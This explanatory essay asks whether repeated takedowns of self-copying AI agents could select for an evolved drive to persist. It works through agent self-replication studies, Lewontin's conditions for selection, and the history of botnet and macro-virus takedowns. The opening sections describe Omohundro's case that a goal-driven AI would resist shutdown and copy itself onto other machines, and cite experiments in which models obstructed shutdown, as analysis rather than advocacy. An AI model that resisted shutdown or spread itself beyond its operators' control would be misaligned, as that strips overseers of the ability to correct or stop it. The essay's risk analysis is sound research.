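# Could Takedowns of Self-Spreading Software Lead AI Agents to Evolve a Drive to Persist?

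## What would it mean for software to evolve a drive to persist?

Self-propagating software is any program that causes copies of itself to run on other machines. Defenders have removed such programs since the 1980s, and the people behind them have sometimes repaired them and released them again. AI agents, which are language models joined to software that lets them act over many steps, raise a new form of the problem because an agent that can copy itself might also change from copy to copy without a programmer rewriting it. If defenders kept removing such agents and a few always survived, the survivors' descendants might come to behave in ways that keep them running. The question is whether that process could produce a drive to persist that no one designed.

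Suppose 10,000 copies of one agent are running on machines without the owners' knowledge. The copies share the same model, but their instruction files have come to differ slightly, and in 100 copies some difference makes removal less likely. Defenders then carry out a coordinated clean-up that removes 90% of the ordinary copies and 80% of the unusual ones, leaving 990 ordinary copies and 20 unusual ones. The survivors copy themselves, all at the same rate, until there are 10,000 again. Unusual copies have gone from 1% of the population to about 2%. Their ratio to ordinary copies doubles with every such clean-up, and after seven they are in the majority. In a small population, chance is more likely to eliminate the unusual copies before they can spread. If there were 100 copies and only one was unusual, the first clean-up would remove it four times out of five.

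In this example, a difference in a file has spread. That difference could be anything from a setting that happens to help the software survive to a standing instruction to stay running no matter what, and only some of these would count as a drive.

### Worms, botnets and takedowns

A worm is software that spreads itself over a network without a user's help. One official definition, in IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, is a program that "can propagate a complete working version of itself onto other hosts". The term came into wide use after the Morris worm infected an estimated 6,000 systems on the early internet in 1988. According to IEEE's *Computer worms*, the Morris worm also prompted the founding of the CERT Coordination Center, a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

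A botnet is a set of compromised machines that a criminal controls remotely, as NIST's *Botnet* explains. IEEE's *Botnet* includes in its definition that the machines still appear to their owners to work normally. The operator is the person or group that runs, repairs and rewrites the malware.

A takedown is a coordinated action to disable malware by seizing servers or domains, cleaning machines or arresting operators. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* describes how police and judicial authorities gained control of the several hundred servers around the world that the botnet Emotet relied on, and redirected victims' machines to the authorities' own servers. When a botnet returns from a takedown with new defences, the obvious explanation is that an operator studied what went wrong and changed the software. For the software to evolve, it would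 have to change and spread without an operator doing that work.

### What an agent can pass to a copy

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) define self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the application code, and the environment in which both run. Much of that code is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The small scaffold in their tests consisted of a fixed routine for reasoning before each action, a tool for running commands, and a memory module that logged the commands and their results.

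*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) gives a longer list of what can persist from one agent to the next, including prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model's behaviour). It cites Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. Changes to an agent can therefore come from the agent itself as well as from the people who built it.

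| What passes to the copy | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by training; for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it |
| Scaffold | The developer or operator; the agent, if it has permission to edit its own code |
| Instructions | The operator; the agent, in systems that let it rewrite its own prompt |
| Memory files | The agent, in ordinary use; anyone whose text ends up in them |

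An agent that reaches its model through a company's servers has no weights to copy, and the company can cut off every copy of the agent at once. An agent built on an open-weight model can carry the weights along, but they are poorly suited to evolution. Copying a weight file is exact and takes little computing, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) concludes that a model that replicates this way cannot evolve, because the copies never differ. Hintze also tried methods that introduce differences. In one, very small models copied their own weights with alterations, which takes no more computing than copying a file, but the lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled. The other methods need a new round of training for every copy. Having one of the smallest pre-trained language models teach a successor took billions of tokens (words or pieces of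 words) and days of computing, and the successor learned only part of what its parent knew.

That conclusion applies only to the weights. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, kept the weights identical and varied only the instructions. Each population had twenty agents running the same Claude model and answering arithmetic problems for simulated money. The simulation replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions were altered copies of profitable agents' instructions. Accuracy started at 37% in two markets with different payment rules. After 25 rounds, it was 94% in the market that fined wrong answers and 10% in the market that charged for every token of output. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or had a memory, so none could have planned for it.

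That study shows that a population can evolve while every member runs the same unchanged model. It is not evidence that agents can replicate unaided, because the experimenters' software did the copying.

### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists have a compact test for whether a population will evolve by natural selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and each has an easy counterpart in software:

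- Variation: individuals differ. Two copies of an agent hold different instruction files.
- Differential reproduction: some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others. Agents with one version of the file leave three copies by the next takedown, and agents with another version leave one.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. A copy of an agent that left many copies receives the same file and tends to leave many too.

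Lewontin stressed how little natural selection requires. It doesn't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, so genes aren't necessary. It also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria are growing in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are already under selection.

Evolution needs mutations that are heritable and harmless, and these are hard to get in code. In Hintze's first experiment, a small model wrote out the program that would build its successor, and its copying mistakes were the mutations. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every altered one failed to work. A mutation survived only after Hintze added comments, which a computer never executes. The word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring carried the error. Instructions in plain English can change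 much more without failing. Pilgrim and colleagues' runs generated 1,751 altered prompts, and every agent in every round still submitted an answer. If agents evolve at all, it seems more likely to happen in their instructions and memories than in their code.

A population can also change without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral control, a comparison population that varied and copied but lost members at random. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, they could not distinguish this rise from chance, but the rewriting may have tended to produce more careful prompts. If surviving agents look different after a series of takedowns, researchers would need the same comparison to tell whether selection caused the change.

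Selection can occur even when humans are involved. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Takedowns fit neither category neatly, because humans remove software but do not control what the survivors copy.

### Three sources of persistence

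Persistence behaviour is any behaviour that keeps a program running or restores it after removal, whatever its cause. The simplest cause is that a person designed it. Eurojust reports that Emotet's many servers were partly meant to make the network more resilient against takedowns. Emotet's operators built in that resilience, so it is evidence of their aims.

Selection can also retain a persistence behaviour that no one wrote. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and copying mistakes produced variants. One variant resisted a chemical that slowed the copying. Without the chemical, both the resistant and the ordinary strands doubled every minute. With it, the resistant strand doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1, so an hour of growth would multiply the ratio of resistant to ordinary strands by about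 42,000. Takedowns would act on agents as the chemical acted on RNA, by favouring variants that resist them.

Müller and his co-authors apply the same reasoning to AI. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that enable escape from it, much as antibiotics and pesticides select for resistance. These are good precedents for resistance but weaker ones for a drive to persist, because a bacterium that survives one antibiotic may still be killed by another.

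The remaining source of a drive to persist is reasoning about goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would resist being turned off, and would try to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, uses "drives" to mean tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such a drive could arise without a population, copying or takedowns. Experiments in which language models have obstructed their own shutdown are relevant to this source, but they are not by themselves evidence that anything has evolved.

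In AI agents, these sources can combine. While doing a task, an agent might work out a way to stay running and record it in a memory file that its copies inherit. The trick would then come from the agent's own problem-solving rather than from a human author or blind chance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian, after the older theory that organisms pass on what they acquire in life, and keeps "Darwinian" for selection among existing variants. Both could operate in the same lineage, a line of copies descended from one ancestor.

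### When persistence is a drive

Software has a persistence drive if it has a general tendency to keep running that no one specified, and it finds new means when familiar ones fail. This is narrower than Omohundro's usage. The idea of finding new means goes back to a passage in William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890), which The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes at length. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going around it. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, soon finds a way over. The filings follow a fixed path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents, while Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path to reach it.

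A timer that checks every minute whether a program is running, and restarts it if not, produces persistence behaviour. But the program fails both halves of the definition. If someone disables the timer, the program stays off, like the filings against the card, and a programmer put the timer there on purpose.

Suppose nobody wrote the timer, and it arose from a chance alteration that spread because copies with it survived more clean-ups. That would be evolved persistence, and a remarkable finding, but the timer would still be a fixed trick rather than a drive. An agent whose operator told it to stay running by any means available may find many ways to do so, but its goal came from the operator and did not evolve.

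A population can look more flexible than any of its members. If one method is blocked, a variant that uses a different method may take over, so the lineage seems to be searching for a way around the block, even though each member may have only what it inherited. The test therefore has to be whether a single running copy finds another route when it meets an obstacle that none of its ancestors met.

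The difference between a drive and a fixed trick matters to defenders because they can block a fixed trick once they understand it. It is also the main reason to ask the question about agents in particular. A conventional worm has no general ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and would have to evolve one from nothing. An agent already has some of that ability, which it applies to whatever task it receives. One inherited sentence in an instruction file might be enough to direct that ability toward keeping itself running. This is an inference from how agents work, and it suggests that a drive is conceivable, but not that one is likely.

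### The steps to a yes

Five conditions must all be met for takedowns to produce such a drive, and people disagree about how close the world is to meeting them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for immediate regulation in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), though they grant that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who argues the other side in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), thinks they overstate how near the danger is.

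1. Agents copy themselves, and their copies can do the same. Humans will at first decide which AI systems receive computing resources, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out, so these agents would have to obtain machines outside that control.
2. The copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Identical weights under identical instructions and memories give selection nothing to work on.
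3. Removal spares some variants more often than others because of those differences. A takedown that removes every copy ends the process, and one that removes copies at random gives it no direction.
4. The survivors regrow. The average number of new copies that each copy produces before its removal is the reproduction number, R. If R stays below 1, the population dies out whatever it has inherited.
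5. What the survivors retain is a drive. The other four steps could all hold and yield only software that resists the takedowns its ancestors met, as the RNA strand resisted one chemical, and that stays off when defenders try something new.

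## How have botnets changed after takedowns?

Botnets provide a long record of what happens when defenders keep removing malicious software and some of it survives. Some botnets came back within weeks, some never came back, and one of the most sophisticated returned in a simpler form. Where there is good evidence about a return, people rebuilt the botnet. But takedowns could also leave sturdier botnets without anyone learning anything, by eliminating the fragile ones. Outside observers can find it hard to distinguish this effect from deliberate changes by the operators.

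### What defenders have to remove

In the simplest kind of botnet, every infected machine gets its commands from one server. Police can disable the botnet by seizing that server, even though the malware stays on every machine. Operators can make this harder by spreading control over servers in several countries, so that police have to act in all those countries at once. They can also give the malware backup addresses to try when the usual server stops responding. Defenders then have to find every backup before they act, because the operator may be able to regain control through one they missed.

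In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another. There is no central server to seize, so defenders have to interfere with the connections among the machines. Their usual tool against all these designs is a sinkhole, a server they control that receives the infected machines' redirected traffic. A sinkhole cuts the operator off from the machines but leaves them infected.

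Sturdier designs take more work. In *Beheading Hydras*, a 2013 study of takedowns, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues note that a botnet that finds its servers through ordinary domain names is much easier to build and manage than a peer-to-peer one. They think this is probably why most botnets still used domain names at the time. An operator who has never faced a takedown has little reason to do the extra work.

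### McColo and Conficker

McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed control servers for several large spam botnets. According to Nadji and colleagues, its network carried essentially nothing but malicious content. In November 2008 the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, and spam fell by about two-thirds. But nobody had cleaned the infected machines, so the operators only needed new hosting for their control servers. Spam was back to normal within months.

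The make-up of spam may change in ways that its total volume doesn't show. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work by Richard Clayton, who examined email statistics from a medium-sized British internet provider around the time of the McColo shutdown. Spam dropped significantly, but some of the provider's detection methods became less effective. One possible explanation is that McColo's customers had been sending the spam that was easiest to recognise, and the remaining spam came from botnets that were better at avoiding filters. If so, the shutdown made the average botnet harder to detect even if no operator changed anything.

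Conficker, a worm that appeared the same month, drew a much larger response. It infected millions of Windows computers, and its early versions looked for instructions at 250 new addresses every day. Defenders worked out the addresses in advance and began registering them first. In March 2009 the operators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day.

Companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names had by then formed the Conficker Working Group. They worked out how the worm chose domain names to contact and arranged for registries around the world to claim or block each day's names in advance. Nadji and colleagues credit the group with preventing the operators from regaining control. That is broadly right, although the operators had also added a peer-to-peer channel, which they used in April 2009 to send an update to some of the machines.

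The working group had far less success cleaning up the infected machines. Six years after defenders cut Conficker off from its operators, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines still carried it. The takedown had made these machines useless to the operators, who eventually abandoned Conficker, but the worm could keep spreading without anyone controlling it.

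Conficker's operators also learned quickly, increasing the number of addresses 200-fold within weeks of the first attempts to block them. But this didn't save the botnet, because defenders organised on the same scale.

### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet that stole bank credentials and helped its operators take more than $100 million. It included between 500,000 and 1 million computers before the takedown, according to TechCentral.ie. Defenders took control of it at the start of June 2014, after earlier attempts had failed. A few days later, two of the people responsible for the takedown gave an anonymous interview to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2014).

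The defenders' account is the best evidence in the record that operators learn from takedowns. One defender said that the operators had studied the earlier attacks and what researchers published about them, and that "they hardened the botnet" in response. The defenders also learned. Their first attack failed because they hadn't known about one of the layers through which the machines communicated. By 2014 they had studied the botnet for two and a half years, and they disabled the peer-to-peer network and its fallback together, because leaving either one running would have made the attack pointless.

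The same defender considered the operators among the most skilled in cybercrime, but said they had sometimes overreacted when hardening the botnet, adding features that defenders could later use against them.

In July the US Justice Department told a court that all or nearly all of the active infected machines were out of the criminals' control. Cleaning them took longer. The number of infected machines fell 31%, from 200,407 in June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to department figures in CRN's *DOJ*.

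Three days later, a new version of Gameover Zeus arrived by spam. It shared about 90% of its code with the original, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2014), but the operators had removed the peer-to-peer component. Sophos' *Gameover Zeus re-emerges without peer-to-peer capability* describes a return to centralised control, with a new set of changing addresses. Defenders still controlled the old network, so the operators had to start again with new victims.

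The operators of Gameover lost an unusually resilient botnet and replaced it with a simpler one, perhaps because that was quicker to build. This doesn't fit well with the idea that takedowns steadily make malware harder to remove. The original botnet had also never grown by itself. Its operators monitored its size to keep it up, and used a separate spam botnet, Cutwail, to infect new machines. In eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker*, Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher at a company that took part in the operation, said that nothing stopped the group from recreating the botnet from scratch, which he had seen happen "time and again".

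### Emotet and Lumma Stealer

Emotet returned more slowly, but with even less of it left. US authorities counted about 1.6 million infected computers over roughly the nine months before the January 2021 takedown, when police took over the several hundred servers Eurojust described. That April, police used the captured system to remove the malware from victims' machines, so this takedown came closer than almost any other to eliminating every copy.

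Emotet came back in November 2021. Its operators had revised the software, and they used TrickBot, a botnet that another criminal group had built, to install it on new machines. They created the new population from the code, skills and business contacts they still had, so no old copy needed to have survived.

Lumma Stealer, a program for stealing passwords and other data that its developers rent to other criminals, recovered faster. In May 2025 Microsoft reported that it had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 domains, and the Justice Department seized the site from which customers ran the malware. The security company Trend Micro saw activity return to around its earlier level during June and July. By then the developers had moved more of their operation to hosting companies that were less likely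 to cooperate with Western police, much as McColo's customers had switched hosts in 2008. They could leave most of the malware unchanged.

### The takedowns of 2026

The largest takedown of 2026 was in the Netherlands. On 2 June, the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) announced that it and the police had acted against a botnet of at least 17 million computers, tablets and smartphones. A security researcher had reported the botnet to the centre. Police seized several servers for investigation, and the hosting provider took the botnet offline.

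According to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Police Dismantle Massive 17-Million-Device Botnet*, the botnet allegedly supplied a residential proxy network, which lets customers send internet traffic through other people's home connections. Slashdot's *Botnet of More Than 17 Million Devices Dismantled* (2026) quotes a report linking it to a Russian company, Asocks, and adds that it was unclear how the botnet gained control of the devices.

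Other operations that year were much smaller. One in March hit four botnets with more than three million devices in total, according to a security executive quoted by Information Security Buzz (2026). In July the FBI and its partners seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service that KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had linked to a botnet of at least two million devices.

Eighteen years after McColo was shut down, the Dutch botnet had reached 17 million devices with no obvious protection against the same kind of takedown. All 200 of its control servers were in one country, and a hosting provider could turn it off.

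| Takedown | Size before | What defenders removed | Immediate effect | Return | What the operators changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Several large spam botnets | One hosting company's internet connection | Spam fell by about two-thirds | Within months | Hosting companies |
| Conficker, 2009 | Millions of machines | The operators' access to backup addresses | Operators lost most of their control, but machines stayed infected | Never recovered as a business | 250 addresses a day became 50,000, and they added a peer-to-peer route |
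| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million machines | Control of the peer-to-peer network and its fallback | Operators lost all or nearly all active machines | About six weeks, as a new botnet | They dropped peer-to-peer control |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million machines over nine months | Several hundred servers, then the malware itself | Near-total removal | Ten months | They revised the code and spread it through another group's botnet |
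| Lumma Stealer, 2025 | 394,000 machines in two months | About 2,300 domains and the customers' control site | A brief disruption | Within weeks | Hosting companies |
| Dutch botnet, 2026 | At least 17 million devices | 200 control servers | The network went offline | Not known | Not known |

The sizes are only a rough guide because some counts cover machines infected at one moment, while others cover every machine seen over several months. Estimates for the Mariposa botnet range from 600,000 machines to more than 15 million.

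### Three operations over a year

Famous cases may be misleading, because people write about botnets that were unusually large or that made a dramatic return. Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations through a year in which each faced a takedown or was closely linked to an operation that did. They used records of 81.5 million downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. For each operation, they measured how many servers were in use, how many times machines downloaded the malware, and how quickly its files changed.

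Dridex, which stole bank credentials, grew during its takedown. Police in several countries ran a 60-day sinkhole operation against it from October to December 2015, after an earlier sinkhole and the arrest of one operator. Dridex used more and more servers throughout the operation, in up to 35 countries, and kept growing until the end of February. Its use of servers rose markedly in the United States and somewhat in Britain, the countries leading the takedown. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have been acting in defiance, criminologists' term for offending that increases in response to punishment. They also suggest that the sinkhole may simply have targeted the servers that controlled infected machines and missed the ones that delivered the malware.

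The Dorkbot worm barely changed in response to a sinkhole and seizure operation in December 2015. Its network activity fell sharply but soon recovered. Throughout the year, it switched its main delivery work from one country's servers to another's. The switching began before the takedown, so the takedown did not prompt it, although it might look like an attempt to evade the police.

The third operation, Upatre, existed to install other malware, notably the bank-theft program Dyre. In November 2015, Russian police arrested Dyre's operators and seized equipment. Upatre's activity fell steeply over the following weeks. In April 2016, it shifted to a different kind of delivery server, and a much wider range of malware began installing it. Ife and colleagues think this could well be an adaptation to the takedown, though the five-month delay means there could be other causes.

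Dridex, Upatre and Dorkbot were all polymorphic malware, which means their code looked different from copy to copy but did the same thing. Up to 60% of Dridex files and 80% of Upatre files disappeared from one weekly sample to the next. Almost all Dorkbot files did, and security software was worst at recognising Dorkbot, which suggests that rapid change helped it avoid detection. But Dorkbot's files changed rapidly both before and after the takedown, so the rapid change was not a response to the takedown.

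Three operations are too few to show what takedowns usually do, and the study had no comparison group of similar malware that police left alone. Ife and colleagues say they can only speculate about why activity rose or fell. They also warn of survivorship bias, since the botnets that police choose to attack may differ from the rest.

They do cite a broader 2015 study by Edwards and colleagues, which modelled how much spam came from different internet providers before and after takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. Those that included a seizure appeared to work best over the long term, which fits the steeper falls that Ife and colleagues saw in Dorkbot and Upatre.

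### Why some botnets survive

A botnet may survive because its design is sturdy, or because defenders missed part of it. Nadji and colleagues found a way to estimate how much defenders had missed. They had records from a large North American internet provider showing which domains its customers' computers looked up. For each takedown they listed the domains that defenders had dealt with, then searched for others connected to the same servers. They compared the two groups over the 14 days around the takedown:

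improvement ratio = median daily lookups of the related domains ÷ median daily lookups of the targeted domains

A ratio well above 1 means that a more thorough takedown could have cut off much more traffic. The ratio was 0.91 for a 2011 takedown of the spam botnet Kelihos, 0.98 for a 2012 takedown of a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit, and 13.8 for the takedown of 3322.org, a domain that hosted a lot of malware. These figures count only the related domains that known malware had contacted. Adding domains that merely looked suspicious would make the first two takedowns seem less complete, but the 3322.org takedown would still be the clear failure.

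Nadji and colleagues tested 10,135 malware samples linked to 3322.org and found none that could generate new addresses or switch to peer-to-peer control. Much of this malware stayed in operation because nobody had targeted its domains. The Kelihos takedown, by contrast, was thorough, but new versions appeared soon afterwards. Samples from before the takedown already contained a peer-to-peer fallback, which Nadji and colleagues think may have helped Kelihos return.

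Two weeks of data can show how complete a takedown was, but not how long its effects lasted. A survey by Nadji and colleagues of 45 botnets active in April 2013 is more useful for understanding the longer term. They ran each botnet's malware while making its usual servers appear unavailable, and recorded what it did. In 25 cases the malware had no fallback, and in another 17 it tried a fixed list of alternatives, which defenders could find and block. Only three botnets had fallbacks that would take more work to counter, because two kept generating new addresses and one used peer-to-peer control. The researchers concluded that defenders could probably disable the other 42 by acting against domains alone.

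### Takedowns that lasted

Some botnets did not return after a takedown. DNSChanger altered the settings of more than 300,000 computers so that its operators could send users to fraudulent websites. In late 2011 the authorities physically seized its servers and US prosecutors charged seven people, which left nobody to rebuild it.

The takedown of the Mariposa botnet nearly failed. Defenders took control of its domains in 2009, but the operators got them back by bribing a domain registrar, without needing to make any technical improvement. Spanish police arrested the suspected operators early the next year, and the arrests did more to end the botnet than the loss of its domains had.

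By contrast, the people behind GameOver Zeus, Emotet and Lumma Stealer mostly remained free. Defenders could keep control of every machine they captured from the GameOver network and still face a new botnet a few weeks later. According to Ife and colleagues, the basic problem with takedowns is that unless defenders remove the whole botnet or prosecute its operators, the operators can revive it and make it more resilient. Operators who stay free often do come back, but the botnets they bring back aren't always more resilient.

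Arrests may look more effective than they are, because police can most easily catch operators who are careless or live in cooperative countries, and those operators might have been less likely to recover anyway. Conficker is also an exception, because its operators abandoned it after defenders had made it nearly useless, without the working group having to catch them.

### Learning or survival?

Takedowns could make the average botnet harder to remove in two ways. Operators could learn from them and change their botnets, or takedowns could eliminate the most fragile botnets, which would raise the average even if the survivors don't change.

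Direct evidence shows that some botnet operators learned from attempts to stop them. Conficker's operators added many more backup addresses as soon as defenders began blocking the existing ones, and GameOver's operators read about the attacks on their network and rewrote its code. The operators of Emotet and Lumma Stealer also made changes in response to their losses, although finding a new hosting company takes little ingenuity.

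Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet active since at least 2003, is the best example of survival. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to its peer-to-peer design, which let it evade efforts to disrupt the whole system. US and European authorities disabled it on 31 August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike considered this its most complex botnet takeover to date.

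Sality's operators may well have learned things over 23 years. But even if they hadn't, a survey of old botnets in 2025 would have made botnets seem to get sturdier with age, because it would have included Sality and missed hundreds of weaker ones that had already gone.

A botnet that is hard to take down can still shrink, however. At its peak, Sality gave its operator access to as many as one million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). The final operation cut off a little more than 15,000. Most of the botnet had disappeared before the takedown that ended it. Any botnet loses machines when their owners clean them or throw them away, whatever the design of its network.

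Several features that look like adaptations to takedowns existed before them. Dorkbot was already moving between servers before its takedown, and Kelihos already had its fallback. Someone who saw either botnet only afterward could easily have concluded that its operators had learned from the takedown. Spam also became harder to filter after the McColo shutdown, but this may be because the spam that survived was already harder to filter, rather than because spammers had learned.

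Takedowns seem to have put fairly weak pressure on the average botnet, though. Strong pressure should have made fragile botnets rare, but 25 of the 45 botnets in Nadji and colleagues' 2013 survey had no backup at all. The survey probably missed some of the sturdiest botnets, because it started from a list of known control domains and a purely peer-to-peer botnet may not use any. But the Dutch takedown shows that a botnet could still become enormous in 2026 with its control servers in one country. New operators keep entering the business with simple designs, and many can probably make money for years before anyone tries to stop them.

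Learning therefore explains most of the documented changes in botnets that came back, while survival helps explain why a few designs lasted so long. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because that would take a census of botnets repeated over many years that recorded each design before defenders attacked it. Ife and colleagues followed three operations for one year, and Nadji and colleagues' survey covered a single month.

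The survivors in this record are also mostly whole botnets, each run by an operator. The copies within a botnet usually have the same abilities, even when polymorphism makes them look different. A copy that escapes a clean-up generally does so because of where it happened to be running, and it has nothing to pass on that would help its descendants escape the next one. When Emotet came back after police had removed nearly every copy, its improvements came from a version its operators had written in the meantime.

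## Has malware ever evolved without a programmer?

Malware has changed by accident many times, and some of the altered copies kept spreading. The clearest cases come from viruses in Microsoft Word documents in the 1990s, where antivirus software sometimes produced the new variant. But there seems to be no documented case of malware that kept improving through a series of accidents, each building on the last. When malware gained an important new ability, a person had almost always written the code for it.

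### New disguises for the same program

Early antivirus scanners searched files for stretches of code from known viruses, so virus writers began to make the code look different in every copy. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) sorts the viruses of the time into five levels of sophistication, from simple ones that did little except copy themselves to polymorphic ones. Polymorphic viruses put a new disguise on each copy but left the program underneath unchanged. Metamorphic viruses went further and rewrote the whole program into different instructions that did the same thing.

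In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, first written in 2008, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) call all this "cryptic variation" because it changes only how a virus looks. Even the most advanced metamorphic viruses behaved the same way from copy to copy, so a rule that recognised a virus's behaviour could catch every copy, however it looked. Antivirus companies took advantage of this by monitoring what programs did. Scanners were still the most popular defence in 1994, but monitoring tools already existed, and companies came to depend on them more as the disguises multiplied.

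A virus's disguise affects whether it survives. If a scanner recognises some disguises and misses others, it removes copies selectively, which is one of the things natural selection needs. But a polymorphic virus gives each new copy a different disguise, so a copy that escapes doesn't pass on the one that saved it. The routine that makes the disguises is inherited, but it is the same in every copy, so later generations are no better at escaping than the first.

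### Are viruses alive?

Spafford mainly asked whether computer viruses are a form of life. He compared them with a published list of nine properties of living things, and they matched some of these well. A virus contains the information needed to copy itself, and the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. Other properties fitted badly. For instance, a virus has no metabolism, because a computer uses about the same energy whether or not a virus is running. Spafford concluded that computer viruses are not alive. Watts (1994) reported in *Hawking says computer virus is form of life* that the physicist Stephen Hawking took the opposite view the same year.

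But software can evolve without being alive, so Spafford's answer on evolution matters more here. Some IBM PC viruses had more than a dozen variants, but he attributed these to people editing the code, and called programmers "the only source of change to computer viruses". He did know of one odd case on the Macintosh, where two strains of a virus interacted to produce infections unlike either parent, though most of these hybrids could not reproduce.

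He accepted that someone might program a virus to evolve. But he expected such a virus to be enormous, probably larger than the operating system it ran on, and doubted that enough machines could run it for evolution to start.

### Accidents in Word documents

Spafford's claim about programmers went out of date almost immediately. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, usually to automate a routine task. The first Word macro virus, Concept, appeared in 1995. Bontchev reports in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* that within a year, macro viruses topped the lists of reported infections worldwide.

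These viruses could survive a lot of damage. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, Chess compares older viruses to an eggshell, which breaks if its shape changes much, and macro viruses to a lump of clay. A macro virus often contained comments, sections that rarely ran, and several copies of the code that spread it. Word's macro language could also skip lines it couldn't interpret. When a fault in Word garbled part of a virus, the rest often still worked.

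Over 70 variants of the macro virus Npad were known when Chess wrote, and virtually all came from simple corruption. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that an error in Word created thousands of macro virus variants.

Other viruses lost or gained whole macros. Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* describes a virus called Rapi, which had a bug that left some of its macros behind when it spread through Word's ordinary save command. The reduced virus soon lost more macros, then settled into a smaller form that copied itself reliably. Antivirus researchers called this "devolving", and Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (1999) notes that some devolved viruses could no longer replicate at all.

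The Cebu virus had the opposite problem, because its author had written it to copy every macro in an infected document, including those that weren't part of the virus. One of Bontchev's customers suspected an infection and installed Microsoft's antivirus tool, which was itself made of macros. Cebu then copied the tool into all the customer's documents.

The closest of these cases to a takedown involved a virus called Dzt, which had two macros that could each spread without the other. Bontchev found that many of the scanners on the market would sometimes misidentify Dzt as a different virus, delete one macro and leave the other running, which created a new virus. Chess suggested that if a popular antivirus program recognised only the deleted macro, the full virus might start to die out while the reduced one spread unnoticed until the program's makers caught up. Removal would then have both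 produced a variant and favoured it, although Chess offers this as a possibility, not an observation.

Neither Chess nor Bontchev measured whether any accidental variant spread better than its parent. CAP, the most successful virus Bontchev discusses, owed much of its success to its author, a 14-year-old boy in Venezuela who made it work in every language version of Word. It spread around the world within weeks. CAP also picked up macros from other viruses, although its author had tried to prevent this. The extra macros made it harder for antivirus products to remove, so accidental variation may have helped it. But the macro that did the copying stayed the same.

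The release of Word 97 was an accidental test of whether being unfamiliar to scanners is enough for a virus to spread. Word 97 used a different macro language from earlier versions and automatically translated old macros, including viruses, when someone opened a document. Scanners that knew the original viruses could not recognise the translated ones. About a thousand macro viruses existed when Word 97 came out, but a year and a half later only five translated ones were reliably in circulation. Bontchev thinks this was partly because organisations were slow to upgrade and partly because Microsoft had built in some protection.

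Chess expected the important new macro viruses to keep coming from people who wrote them on purpose.

### Viruses that infected worms

Separate pieces of malware have also combined by accident. A virus spreads by attaching itself to program files, and a worm is a program file. If both are on the same computer, the virus may infect the worm, which then carries it to other machines. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) reports that the security company Bitdefender found 40,000 of these hybrids among 10 million malware files, or 0.4%.

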